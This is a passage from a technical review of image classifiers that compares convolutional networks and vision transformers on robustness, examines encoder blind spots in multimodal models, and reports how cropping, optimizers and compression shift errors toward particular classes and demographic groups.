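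Another way to compare networks is by their sensitivity to an image's coarse content, such as gradual changes in brightness, and to its fine content, such as sharp edges. In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) blended the coarse or fine content of one image into another and measured how much the scores of fine-tuned CLIP models changed. The ratio of coarse to fine sensitivity was 3.18 for a vision transformer, 1.59 for a ResNet with 50 layers and 0.57 for one with 101 layers. The two ResNets differed from each other by a larger factor than the transformer differed from the smaller ResNet.

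Chang and colleagues then adjusted the networks to shift this balance. Models that favored coarse content tended to do better on unfamiliar kinds of images, while those more sensitive to fine content held up better against attacks aimed at them. The best balance therefore depends on which failures a developer most needs to avoid.

### The dispute over robustness

Early studies found transformers more robust than convolutional networks. Paul and Chen compared transformers with BiT, a family of enlarged ResNets with similar pretraining. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that classifiers often misclassify, a large transformer got 28.10% right, 4.3 times the accuracy of a BiT model with somewhat more parameters. On corrupted images, the transformer made 45% as many errors as AlexNet, while the BiT model made 58% as many.

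The transformers lost their advantage when the corruption was a change in contrast. An ordinary ResNet-50 also scored higher than the large transformer, 22.3% to 20.0%, in a test of whether an altered background misleads a model. Paul and Chen suspect that cutting the image into patches makes local structure harder to process. They used publicly available models whose training differed in the optimizer and other settings, so their results can't isolate the effect of architecture.

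Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) objected in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* that other early studies had compared a ResNet-50 of about 25 million parameters with a transformer of about 86 million. They instead compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a transformer of about 22 million parameters, and trained both for 100 passes through ImageNet. Their accuracies were almost the same, 76.8% for DeiT-S and 76.9% for ResNet-50.

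Without adversarial training, neither DeiT-S nor ResNet-50 classified any images correctly under a strong attack at the usual perturbation limit for ImageNet. After adversarial training, DeiT-S got 40.32% right under an attack that refines its perturbation in 100 steps, and ResNet-50 got 32.26%. Bai and colleagues then replaced ResNet-50's ReLU function with GELU, a smooth alternative that transformers use, and its score rose to 40.27%, nearly matching DeiT-S. They describe GELU as part of the transformer's training recipe, but it is a component of the network, so the gap came from an architectural difference other than attention.

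A second advantage for DeiT-S came from data augmentation. When an attacker pasted four small textured patches onto each image, DeiT-S classified 47.7% of the images correctly and ResNet-50 classified 19.7%. DeiT-S had been trained with CutMix, which pastes pieces of other images into each training image, and ResNet-50 had not. CutMix alone raised ResNet-50's score to 49.1%.

The transformer kept an advantage on out-of-distribution images, which differ in kind from those in the training set. Bai and colleagues tried several learning-rate schedules, optimizers and augmentations to find the best recipe for ResNet-50. In the table, corruption error is the error score on ImageNet-C, and the stylized images have had their local texture removed.

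| Model | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet-A accuracy | Corruption error | Stylized-image accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard recipe | 76.9% | 3.2% | 57.9 | 8.3% |
| ResNet-50, best recipe | 75.7% | 6.3% | 52.3 | 10.8% |
| DeiT-S | 76.8% | 12.2% | 48.0 | 13.0% |

The better recipe closed more than half of the gap on corrupted and stylized images and about a third of it on ImageNet-A. Bai and colleagues attributed the rest to attention. As evidence, they showed that a ResNet-50 trained to imitate DeiT-S's outputs remained far less robust than DeiT-S, while a DeiT-S trained to imitate ResNet-50 was far more robust than ResNet-50. This is good evidence that architecture matters, but the two networks differ in much more than attention.

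Wang, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?*, tested some of those other differences. They built convolutional networks with about the same computing cost as DeiT-S and trained them with DeiT's recipe for 300 passes over the training data. Their first change was to split the input image into 16-pixel patches, as a transformer does. In one network, this lowered the corruption error from 47.9 to 43.9 and raised accuracy on stylized images from 12.9% to 17.0%, but ordinary accuracy fell from 79.7% to 77.9%. Patches 4 pixels wide slightly worsened the corruption error. So coarse patches can help with corrupted images, even though they discard detail needed to recognize small objects.

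The second change was to enlarge the filters from 3×3 to up to 11×11, so each layer combined information from a wider area. The third was to keep only one activation function and one normalization step (which rescales a layer's values) in each block of layers, instead of three of each. Keeping the single activation function in the wrong place, however, cut one network's ordinary accuracy from 79.7% to 67.8%.

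With all three changes, the best network, which used no attention, had a corruption error of 40.9, compared with 42.8 for DeiT-S. It correctly classified 20.2% of stylized images and 35.2% of sketches, compared with 16.2% and 29.1% for DeiT-S. Its ordinary accuracy was slightly lower, at 79.2% compared with 79.8%. Results varied little over three random seeds.

Wang and colleagues chose the filter sizes and layer positions by comparing results on the same robustness tests but did not tune DeiT-S this way, so the margins probably overstate the convolutional networks' advantage somewhat. They also left ImageNet-A, where the transformer's advantage had been hardest to remove, out of their four main tests. Still, their results show that a network does not need attention to handle corrupted or stylized images well.

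### A comparison of 326 models

Hesse and colleagues compared many published ImageNet classifiers on nine qualities: accuracy, three kinds of robustness, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right), class balance, reliance on the object instead of the background, reliance on shape, and number of parameters. To measure the effect of one factor, they compared groups of models that were as similar as possible in other respects. For example, they tested the effect of adversarial training using only adversarially trained networks that also had a standard version.

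They compared only convolutional designs from 2020 or later, paired them with transformers whose size differed by at most a million parameters, and balanced the training methods across the two groups. The table gives group averages. Robustness scores are accuracy on altered images divided by accuracy on clean ones. An asterisk marks differences with p < 0.05, and a dagger marks those with p < 0.1.

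| Change | Accuracy | Adversarial robustness | Corruption robustness | Out-of-distribution robustness | Class balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network → transformer | 0.81 → 0.81 | 0.11 → 0.20 | 0.62 → 0.69* | 0.54 → 0.62* | 0.79 → 0.80 |
| Larger training set, convolutional networks | 0.82 → 0.84 | 0.14 → 0.15 | 0.67 → 0.71 | 0.60 → 0.60 | 0.80 → 0.80 |
| Larger training set, transformers | 0.81 → 0.84* | 0.21 → 0.17 | 0.69 → 0.75† | 0.61 → 0.69† | 0.79 → 0.80† |
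| Adversarial training | 0.82 → 0.74* | 0.12 → 0.52* | 0.66 → 0.62 | 0.60 → 0.63 | 0.80 → 0.78† |
| Self-supervised pretraining, whole network fine-tuned | 0.81 → 0.84* | 0.16 → 0.24* | 0.67 → 0.73 | 0.58 → 0.73* | 0.79 → 0.81* |
| Self-supervised pretraining, only last layer trained | 0.81 → 0.75 | 0.20 → 0.10* | 0.66 → 0.61 | 0.58 → 0.59 | 0.81 → 0.78† |

Hesse and colleagues conclude that transformers do better on almost every quality, but they urge caution because they controlled this comparison less tightly than the others. The evidence for an advantage is firm on corruptions, out-of-distribution images and reliance on the object. The apparent advantage under adversarial attack is not statistically significant, which fits Bai and colleagues' finding that it can disappear.

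The larger training set was ImageNet-21k, which has many more classes and images than the usual 1,000-class ImageNet. Training on it improved the out-of-distribution robustness of transformers by 0.08, as much as switching from convolutional networks to transformers did, but it did not improve the robustness of convolutional networks. So the benefit of a transformer may depend on how much data the developer has.

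Self-supervised pretraining teaches a network from images without labels, for example by having it fill in missing parts. It improved most qualities when developers then fine-tuned the whole network, but not when they trained only the last layer. The pretraining also often used more images, so some of its benefit may come from the extra data.

Class balance is the measure closest to a systematic weakness. It combines how much accuracy and average confidence vary between classes, and a higher score means less variation. Adversarial training lowered the score from 0.80 to 0.78, which corresponds to an increase in the typical spread between classes from about 20 to 22 percentage points. Using adversarial training to protect a model from attack may therefore make its weakest classes weaker. Across all 326 models, less accurate ones also tended to be less balanced, so the drop in balance may come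 partly from the general loss of accuracy.

Models trained to match images with text scored 0.90 on class balance, compared with 0.79 for networks trained on labels, but their confidence was much less reliable. Half of the class balance measure is based on confidence, so a model that is similarly unsure about every class can score well even if its accuracy varies between classes.

Convolutional networks and vision transformers both make lopsided errors, mistaking one category for another more often than the reverse. Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026), in *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry*, compared people and networks that sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories. People made mild confusions between many pairs of categories. Networks tended to assign images from several categories to a few dominant ones, without making the reverse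 mistake. In pairs where confusion ran more one way than the other, the imbalance was over three times as large for networks as for people. The main experiment used convolutional networks, but among 15 modern architectures, every family, including transformers, also showed a larger overall imbalance than people did.

### Image encoders in multimodal models

Many multimodal models answer questions about pictures by combining a pretrained vision transformer with a language model. The vision transformer, called the encoder, turns the picture into embeddings, and a small connecting network passes these to the language model. If the encoder discards a detail, the language model can at best guess it.

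*Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) describes a search for such losses in CLIP, a widely used encoder that learns to give a picture and its caption similar embeddings. The researchers looked for pairs of images that CLIP embedded almost identically but DINOv2, an encoder trained on images alone, did not. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when the embeddings point the same way, and selected pairs that scored above 0.95 in CLIP and below 0.6 in DINOv2.

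The test had 300 simple questions about 150 such pairs, including whether a dog faces left or right. A model got credit for a pair only if it answered correctly for both images, so guessing would score 25%. People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly. Most of the multimodal models tested in late 2023 scored below 25% on pairs, and even GPT-4V scored more than 50 points below people.

The researchers sorted the differences within pairs into nine visual patterns and tested larger CLIP-type models on 15 pairs for each. More parameters and training data helped with only two patterns, color and the state of an object. A model with 5 billion parameters got 67% of the pairs right for each of those but only 13% for orientation. Higher resolution raised the original CLIP's average only from 19.3% to 20.0%, and it made two newer models slightly worse. A single pair changes a pattern's score by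 6.7 points, so small differences in those scores mean little.

Architecture is an unlikely cause, because the CLIP and DINOv2 encoders in the search were both large vision transformers with 14-pixel patches, but they were trained differently. A caption usually names the dog but not the direction it faces, so CLIP can match pictures to captions without recording direction. Mixing DINOv2's embeddings into a multimodal model improved its performance on the paired questions, but the researchers had selected the pairs because DINOv2 could tell the images in each pair apart, which favored DINOv2. Using mostly DINOv2 embeddings made the model worse at following instructions, though alternating the two encoders' outputs avoided this.

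### Lost information or unused information

Nearly identical embeddings may still contain the missing detail. A cosine similarity of 0.95 corresponds to an angle of about 18 degrees, which is large enough for a consistent difference that another network could learn to detect. *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP* (2026) finds that even an encoder with additional image-to-image training often assigns lower similarity to two images of the same class than to two of different classes, and argues that this is normal for a general-purpose encoder.

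*Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP* (Li, Koh and Du, 2025) compared CLIP with multimodal models that use the same encoder. The multimodal models did much better on tasks involving spatial relations and fine detail, so the encoder must have kept information that CLIP's matching procedure didn't extract.

The language model can also fail to use information it receives. In *Vision language models are blind* (2024), multimodal models often gave wrong answers to questions about simple shapes, such as whether two circles overlap. A simple classifier trained on the encoder's output answered the circle question with 100% accuracy. Fu, Bonnen and colleagues found a similar gap on six visual tasks in *Hidden in plain sight* (2025). The visual information survived through the layers of the multimodal models, but their answers were often no better than chance. In *Anchored, Not Graded*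 (2026), a simple predictor could recover the slant of a surface from the encoder of Qwen2.5-VL, although the full model judged slant poorly.

A better encoder may help even when the current one loses no information. *On the Perception Bottleneck of VLMs for Chart Understanding* (2025) reports that an improved CLIP encoder made chart details easier to extract, and that the multimodal model built on it learned faster and performed better. To decide which part to work on first, a developer can train a simple classifier to predict a detail from the embeddings. If the classifier succeeds, the encoder has kept the detail, and the language model or its connection to the encoder is the better place to start.

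Some errors depend on what else is in the picture. In *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?*, Fathi, Ayar and colleagues (2026) tested whether OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, could identify the color of a fruit. It was right 96% of the time when the fruit was alone but only 11% when a second object was present. In 87% of the two-object cases, it chose the other object's color. When the fruits had artificial colors, such as orange strawberries, the same network was right in 62% of two-object cases. Associations in the training data between fruits and their usual colors therefore probably caused many of the errors.

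Multimodal models have improved but still fail at simple visual tasks. On a benchmark of illusions and visual anomalies in *Seeing Is Believing?* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro averaged 69.23% and scored around 44% in its weakest category, while Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 55.01%. On *Blind-Spots-Bench* (2026), which collects tasks that are easy for people, Gemini 3.1 Pro also scored much higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but several models scored below 10% on one kind of task. Neither benchmark repeats the paired-image test, and a low score on either could come from the encoder or the language model.

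### How much is due to architecture?

Architecture affects which images a network gets wrong, but the labels "convolutional" and "transformer" describe that effect poorly. Wang and colleagues' three changes lowered the corruption error of their best convolutional network by 7.0 points, while the error of DeiT-S, a transformer, was 5.1 points lower than that of the unmodified version. All three networks had the same training images and recipe. Changing the design of a convolutional network can therefore reduce corruption error more than switching to a transformer.

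Comparisons of published models are weaker evidence because the models have different training histories. *Do VLMs Need Vision Transformers?* (2026) describes a partial solution for multimodal models, which is to swap the pretrained encoder while keeping the language model, training data and procedure the same. This isolates the choice of encoder, but not the effect of its architecture unless the encoders also had the same pretraining.

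Whether an architecture works as intended can depend on the type of image. *Anatomy of a Failure* (Oh, Kwark and colleagues, 2026) reports that ResNet-50, trained to find tumors in prostate tissue, reached 83.9% accuracy on images of stained tissue but only 76.4% on infrared images of the same tissue, even though the infrared images carry more chemical information. When another network converted the infrared images into artificial stained ones, accuracy rose to 83.2%, so the infrared images had contained enough information to nearly match the result on stained tissue.

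Oh and colleagues then removed all spatial detail and retrained the networks. Accuracy fell by more than 20 points on stained images but by less than 0.5 points on infrared ones. On infrared images, the convolutional network had barely used the spatial patterns its filters are meant to detect.

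## How do training settings decide which classes and groups are served worst?

Training settings can change which errors a network makes, even when its architecture stays the same. Cropping the training images more tightly, for example, may raise average accuracy by two percentage points while lowering accuracy on a single class by twenty.

### Random cropping

Most image classifiers train on random crops, usually made with Random Resized Crop. This procedure picks a random share of the image's area, cuts out a rectangle of that size and rescales it to the network's input size. By default the share ranges from 8% to 100%, so about a quarter of the crops keep less than 30% of the image. Training on these crops teaches the network to recognize an object from any of its parts. The minimum share is a hyperparameter, and lowering it makes the augmentation stronger.

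A tight crop can look like a member of another class. If the crop covers only the lower corner of a car, the network trains on a picture of a wheel labeled "car". Other training images show wheels labeled "wheel". Because nearly identical pictures now have different labels, the network begins to classify wheels as cars, so cropping the car images lowers accuracy on "wheel".

In *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022) measured such losses by training ResNet-50 on ImageNet with lower limits on crop area from 100% (no cropping) down to 8%. They averaged the results over 20 training runs, so the random seed can't explain much of the differences. Stronger cropping raised average accuracy but cut accuracy on "barn spider" from 68% to 46% and on "academic gown" from 62% to 40%.

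Researchers showed six pretrained networks crops of various sizes to measure how much of an image each class needs. On average, recognition began to fail when less than about 30% of the image remained. Some classes were still recognizable at 8%, while others were already harder to recognize at around 50%, and these differences were largely consistent across the six architectures. A training set with equal numbers of images per class therefore becomes unbalanced once the images are cropped, because some classes keep far more usable examples than others.

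Tuning for average accuracy sets one limit for all 1,000 classes. The default of 8% gave an average of 77.14%, and the best single limit, 10%, gave 77.29%. Using the best limit for each class would have raised the average to 79.37%, though this figure is probably a little optimistic because it takes the best of several measurements for each class.

Balestriero and colleagues found that, like cropping, weight decay and dropout raised accuracy on some classes and lowered it on others. Weight decay pulls all weights toward zero during training, and dropout switches off random parts of the network at each step. The researchers had expected both to treat classes more evenly because neither contains an assumption about what a car or a spider looks like. For each class, they then tested the hypothesis that a setting had improved accuracy. With random cropping, they rejected it at 95% confidence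 for 4.5% of classes in ResNet-50, 1.0% in a small vision transformer and 0.1% in ConvNeXt-Tiny. With weight decay, they rejected it for 30.3% of classes in ResNet-50 and 78.8% in ConvNeXt-Tiny. ConvNeXt-Tiny therefore had the fewest classes harmed by cropping but the most harmed by weight decay, so a setting that is safe for one architecture may not be safe for another.

A training setting can also lower accuracy for people who didn't choose it. Many developers download a network pretrained on ImageNet and train only a new final layer for their own task. When Balestriero and colleagues did this for iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs with 10,000 classes, adding random crops to the ImageNet pretraining lowered accuracy on one class from 70% to 30%. This is an extreme case picked from thousands, but a developer whose application depends on that class would have no reason to suspect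 that cropping was the cause.

### Ambiguous labels

Part of the drop in accuracy comes from the labels. ImageNet gives each picture a single label, although many pictures show several objects and some classes are practically the same, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses". Stronger cropping makes a network predict "sunglasses" more often, so its measured accuracy on "sunglass" falls even though both labels are correct for those pictures.

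Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, repeated the cropping experiment and scored it twice, first with the original labels and then with a corrected set that accepts any plausible label. Human annotators made the corrected set by checking labels proposed by large vision models. Across the 50 classes that lost the most accuracy under the original labels, the average drop shrank from 5 points to 1 under the corrected ones. Accuracy on "barn spider" fell from 63% to 47% under the original labels, but under the corrected labels it was highest with the strongest cropping. So the best-known example of the effect is mostly a labelling problem.

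Some classes still lose accuracy after the labels are corrected. The 1-point figure covers classes chosen for their drop under the original labels, and other classes do worse. With corrected labels, 37 classes lost more than 4 points, down from 83 with the original labels, though none lost more than 11. Each loss is measured from the class's accuracy at its best cropping level, which somewhat inflates small losses but is unlikely to produce the larger ones.

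The researchers sorted the main confusions in the most affected classes by cause. About 16% involved nearly identical classes, such as "monitor" and "screen". Another 21% involved objects that tend to appear together. For example, a photograph of a graduate may be labeled "academic gown", and a tight crop may keep only the flat cap, so the network learns to mislabel a cap alone as "academic gown". The largest group, 53%, involved similar but distinct objects, such as a frying pan and a wok, which rarely share a correct label. The remaining 10% were confusions between unrelated objects, such as a bath towel and a pillow, that appeared only under strong cropping.

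The training data also contributed. ImageNet has 104 classes with fewer training images than the rest, and 21% of these were among the most affected. When cropping makes two classes look alike, the one with fewer examples is probably more likely to lose accuracy.

### Changing the class that absorbs the errors

Balestriero and colleagues tried not cropping images from the classes that cropping harms, but accuracy on those classes still fell. They suspected that cropping most of the training set biases the whole network, so that exempting a few classes makes little difference.

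According to Kirichenko and colleagues, exempting "wheel" from random cropping leaves in place the tight crops of cars, which still train the network to label a wheel as a car. It also removes the varied examples that had been helping the network learn wheels. The cropping should be changed for "car" instead, because that is the label the network wrongly gives to wheels.

To find such classes, they counted each class's false positives, meaning images of other classes that the network assigned to it, and picked the classes whose false positives grew most as cropping got stronger. Turning cropping off for these classes would have made the network miss more of their own images, so they gave each of these classes the limit that minimized its false positives and misses together. All other classes kept the 8% limit. The table shows the results for ResNet-50, scored with the original labels.

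| Cropping policy | All 1,000 classes | 50 most harmed classes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard limit of 8% for every class | 76.79% | 53.93% |
| Mild limit of 60% for every class | 74.65% | 59.11% |
| No random cropping for the harmed classes | 76.11% | 43.02% |
| Adjusted limit for 50 classes that absorb errors | 76.68% | 56.34% |

The last policy raised accuracy on the harmed classes by 2.4 points (the paper reports 2.5) and lowered overall accuracy by 0.1 points. Milder cropping for all classes raised accuracy on the harmed classes by twice as much but lowered overall accuracy by more than 2 points. In a small vision transformer, adjusting only 10 classes raised accuracy on the harmed classes from 52.28% to 55.49%.

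These gains may be overstated. The original labels exaggerate the harm, so some of the improvement could come from swapping one acceptable answer for another. The researchers also seem to have chosen the classes and limits by counting errors on the same images they used for the final scores. These problems are less likely to explain the failed remedy's result, because exempting the harmed classes lowered their scores by almost 11 points.

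Other augmentations harm different classes. Kirichenko and colleagues found that random color changes tend to make models confuse classes that differ mainly in color or texture. *The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2023) reports that combining two training images into one also harms some classes. Methods of this kind include CutMix, which had protected ResNet-50 against pasted patches. *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) measures how much augmentation widens the range of accuracies across classes and proposes a training method that reduced this widening on five datasets.

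Kirichenko and colleagues recommend training a second model with milder augmentation and comparing the two models class by class. This requires one extra training run. The comparison should include false positives, since a model can become more accurate on one class while mislabeling more images from similar classes as that class.

### Optimizer, batch size and depth

People in photographs can also be grouped into slices by age, gender or skin type. Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, studied which training choices affect such groups most. Their benchmark, NH-Fair, uses seven image datasets, each with a classification task and two groups to compare. They measured accuracy on all but the two medical datasets, where they used AUC, the probability that the model gives a random malignant case a higher score than a random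 benign one.

They started from a pretrained ResNet-18 and varied one choice at a time: four optimizers, six batch sizes (the number of images the network processes before each update to its weights) from 32 to 1,024, and four ResNet depths from 18 to 101 layers. For each choice, they calculated the standard deviation of the gap between the two groups across the options, which the table gives in percentage points.

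| Dataset | Task | Groups | Optimizer | Batch size | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Wavy hair | Men, women | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| UTKFace | Gender | White, non-white | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.11 |
| FairFace | Ethnicity | Men, women | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| Facet | Visible face | Men, women | 1.11 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| HAM10000 | Malignant skin lesion | Younger, older | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| Fitz17k | Malignant skin condition | Lighter, darker skin | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.48 |
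| Waterbirds | Land or water bird | Land, water background | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.37 |

The optimizer had the largest effect on the gap in six of the seven datasets. Across all five measures that Tan and colleagues used, it had the largest effect in 23 of 35 cases.

On Facet, two common optimizers, SGD and AdamW, gave almost the same accuracy, 67.55% and 67.46%, but the gap between men and women was 4.31 points with SGD and 6.80 with AdamW. Selecting a model by average accuracy alone would have missed this difference.

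Some of the variation is noise, since repeated runs with the same settings also gave different gaps. On HAM10000, the standard deviation between runs was about 2 points, so averages over five runs per optimizer would vary by about 0.9 points even if the optimizer made no difference. That is more than the 0.68 in the table. The result for Fitz17k is also close to what chance would produce, so the evidence for an optimizer effect is weak on these medical images. The evidence is good on CelebA and Facet, where the effect is several times larger than chance would explain.

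No optimizer was best on every dataset. On CelebA, SGD gave a gap of 6.76 points and Adam 7.89, but on UTKFace Adam's gap was smaller, at 2.26 points against 3.30 for SGD. Tan and colleagues advise spending most of the tuning budget on the optimizer and its learning rate. They tuned the two together and give no separate figures for the learning rate, so its share of the effect is unclear.

Depth mattered less in most datasets. The one large exception was Waterbirds, where going from 18 to 50 layers raised accuracy on the worse-served group from 84.20% to 88.51%. In multimodal models, size had no consistent effect. The average gap grew from 3.89 to 7.30 points as LLaVA-1.6 went from 7 to 34 billion parameters, but shrank from 10.53 to 3.21 points as Gemma 3 went from 4 to 27 billion.

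Tan and colleagues found that the usual form of weight decay changed most measures by less than 0.5 points compared with none, whereas Balestriero and colleagues found that it failed to help a large share of ImageNet classes. The results may differ because Balestriero and colleagues looked at 1,000 narrow classes over a range of strengths, while Tan and colleagues compared two broad groups at tuned strengths. Losses on a few kinds of image could easily cancel out within a group as broad as "women".

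Starting from pretrained weights instead of random ones usually raised accuracy, including for the worse-served group, but didn't reliably narrow the gap.

### Why Adam and SGD learn different features

At each training step, an optimizer computes the gradient, which tells it how fast the error would change if it changed each weight. SGD (stochastic gradient descent) moves every weight in proportion to its gradient. Adam first divides by a running measure of how large that weight's gradients have recently been, so a weight with small gradients can move about as far as one with large gradients. With the running averages removed, only the sign of the gradient g matters:

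$$\text{SGD: } w \leftarrow w-\eta\, g \qquad\qquad \text{simplified Adam: } w \leftarrow w-\eta\,\operatorname{sign}(g)$$

Here w is a weight and η is the learning rate. Suppose an obvious cue produces a gradient of 1.0 and a subtler cue a gradient of 0.1. SGD moves the obvious cue's weight ten times as far as the subtler cue's, while simplified Adam moves both by the same amount. A model trained with Adam may therefore learn the subtler cue while one trained with SGD still relies on the obvious one.

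In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) proved a version of this for a small two-layer network. Their data are points on a plane. One class forms a cluster on the left, and the other forms two clusters on the right, one high and one low. Horizontal position alone separates most of the points, but the best boundary bends around the left cluster. With SGD in the limit of tiny steps, every unit ends up responding only to horizontal position, and the boundary is a straight line. With simplified Adam, some units respond to a combination of horizontal and vertical position, and the boundary bends. In a simulation with full Adam, the bend improved accuracy by only 0.32 percentage points.

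The difference was much larger when the obvious cue was misleading. The researchers put a colored patch in the corner of images of handwritten digits, red for a zero and green for a one or a two, and swapped the colors in the test images. A network trained with SGD got 66.6% of the test images right, and one trained with Adam got 86%.

In another test, each image had a digit in the top half and a car or truck in the bottom half. The vehicle always matched the correct answer, while the digit matched it in 95% of training images. On the worst group, where the digit didn't match the vehicle, accuracy was 0.81% with SGD and 14.17% with Adam. When the researchers retrained only the final layer on balanced data, accuracy on that group rose to 71.04% with SGD and 84.66% with Adam. Both networks had learned a good deal about vehicles that their original final layers mostly didn't use, and the one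 trained with Adam had learned more.

Vasudeva and colleagues also report better worst-group accuracy with Adam on CelebA and Waterbirds, but Tan and colleagues found the opposite on CelebA. The two studies used different tasks and defined groups differently. Vasudeva and colleagues classified blond hair, which is much rarer among the men in the dataset than among the women, and looked at combinations such as blond men, where a misleading cue hurts accuracy most. Tan and colleagues classified wavy hair and compared all men with all women.

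I take this to be a disagreement about scope more than about facts.

Adam's advantage may be limited to cases where a simple cue is misleading, and Vasudeva and colleagues note that a preference for simple features can help on ordinary test images. A developer who expects a misleading cue has a reason to try Adam but still has to measure the model's performance on each group.

### Specialized methods against a tuned baseline

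Researchers have proposed many methods that aim to treat groups more equally. Some show the network more images of rare groups, some add a penalty for unequal results, and others correct the model after training. Studies often compare these methods with an ordinary model with untuned settings, which makes the new method look better.

Tan and colleagues tuned each specialized method and ordinary training separately, running 100 to 200 trials of each per dataset. They chose the ordinary model by a rule that considers both groups' accuracy. Most of the specialized methods did not reliably beat that model, and none did best on all seven datasets.

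Penalizing unequal results during training often reduced accuracy. On CelebA, GapReg narrowed the gap between groups from 6.76 to 5.90 points, but accuracy on the worse-served group also fell, from 83.76% to 83.17%. The gap narrowed because accuracy fell further on the better-served group. The specialized methods did better on Waterbirds, where retraining only the final layer on balanced data raised accuracy on the worse-served group from 84.20% to 89.09%. Tan and colleagues suspect that a misleading background is easier to correct than the differences between groups of people, and they warn against judging fairness methods by Waterbirds.

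They recommend RandAugment, which applies randomly chosen changes such as rotations and shifts, and say it improves both accuracy and fairness. Their figures support the accuracy claim better than the fairness claim. RandAugment raised accuracy on the worse-served group in six datasets and left it unchanged in the seventh, but the gap between groups widened in five of the seven, usually by a fraction of a point, because the better-served group often gained slightly more. Whether that counts as fairer depends on whether fairness means a smaller gap or better accuracy for the worse-served group.

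This is consistent with the harm from cropping, because most of these tasks have two classes and so there are few neighboring classes to confuse. Tan and colleagues also left out RandAugment's color changes, which could have altered skin type. That precaution requires knowing in advance what the task depends on.

Tuning also matters for private training. Differentially private SGD limits how much a model can reveal about any one person in its training data by capping each image's influence on an update and adding noise. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (2025) compares it with ordinary SGD across many hyperparameter settings on CelebA. Private training lowered accuracy and widened the gap between groups at all settings except those that already worked badly for ordinary SGD. Within each method, the more accurate settings tended to have smaller gaps. But settings that worked well for ordinary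 SGD could do considerably worse with private training, so a developer who switches to private training late should tune again.

### Pruning and quantization

Developers often compress a network to fit it on a phone or a camera. Pruning sets a share of the weights, usually the smallest ones, to zero, and that share is the network's sparsity. Quantization keeps all the weights but stores each with less precision, for example in 8 bits instead of the usual 32, so each weight can take only 256 values. Sparsity and precision are in effect hyperparameters, although developers often choose them after they have finished comparing models.

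Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, trained 30 ResNet-50 models on ImageNet at each level of pruning. For each class, they subtracted each model's overall accuracy from its accuracy on that class, then tested whether pruning changed this difference. This shows which classes lost or gained accuracy relative to the rest, apart from any general decline.

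| Compression | Accuracy | Classes significantly affected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | – |
| 30% pruned | 76.46% | 68 |
| 50% pruned | 75.87% | 170 |
| 70% pruned | 75.02% | 372 |
| 90% pruned | 72.60% | 637 |
| 16-bit | 76.65% | 58 |
| 8-bit, dynamic range | 76.10% | 144 |
| 8-bit, fixed-point | 76.46% | 119 |

At 90% sparsity, accuracy fell by 4 points and 637 of the 1,000 classes shifted relative to the average. That count includes classes that gained, but the losses were larger than the gains and fell on fewer classes. It also includes some false alarms, because the test has a 5% error rate and would flag about 50 classes even if compression changed nothing. The counts for 16-bit storage and 30% pruning are not far above 50.

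Hooker and colleagues conclude that quantization does less uneven harm than pruning. Comparing the 637 classes affected by pruning 90% of the weights with the 119 affected by quantization exaggerates the difference, because that much pruning is a far more drastic change. Fixed-point quantization and 30% pruning gave exactly the same accuracy, but quantization affected more classes. Quantization does look better for a given saving in memory. Storing weights in 8 bits cuts their size to a quarter, while pruning 70% of them saves slightly less and affected 372 classes.

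The researchers also looked for "sensitive" images, on which the pruned models' most common answer differed from the unpruned models'. At 90% sparsity, these made up about 10% of the test set. They were already hard for unpruned models, which classified only 39.81% of a sample of them correctly. When 85 people examined 1,230 images, they judged that 20% of the sensitive images had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9% of the others, and that 59% showed several objects, compared with 40%. As with the cropping results, the models may have switched between equally acceptable answers for some of the 637 classes, and rescoring with corrected labels could lower that count.

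Compression can also increase errors more for some groups of people than for others. Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020), in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, trained a small ResNet to detect blond hair in CelebA, where blond men make up 0.85% of the training images and blond women 14%. Removing 95% of the weights lowered accuracy from 94.73% to 93.39%. The rate at which the model wrongly labelled men blond rose by 49.5% in relative terms, compared with 6.3% for women.

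These relative increases correspond to absolute changes of less than half a percentage point. The false positive rate rose from 0.93% to about 1.4% for men and from 4.12% to about 4.4% for women. Missed detections increased much more, from 63% to about 68% of blond men and from 19% to about 27% of blond women. Total errors rose by about a quarter for both men and women. Pruning clearly did uneven damage, but which group it hurt more depends on the type of error counted. The model's worst weakness, its failure to detect most blond men, existed before pruning.

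### Why pruning harms some groups more

Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, explain the uneven damage by looking at each group's error around the trained weights. Let Δ be the change that pruning makes to the weights and R(a) the resulting increase in average loss (the penalty that training minimizes) for group a. Ignoring smaller terms,

$$R(a)\;\le\;\|g_a\|\,\|\Delta\|+\tfrac12\,\lambda_a\,\|\Delta\|^2$$

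The double bars denote the length of a vector. The gradient g_a shows how steeply the group's loss changes at the trained weights, and λ_a measures how sharply that loss curves in the most curved direction. Pruning changes the weights by the same Δ for every group, so the loss can increase more for a group with a steeper slope or sharper curve.

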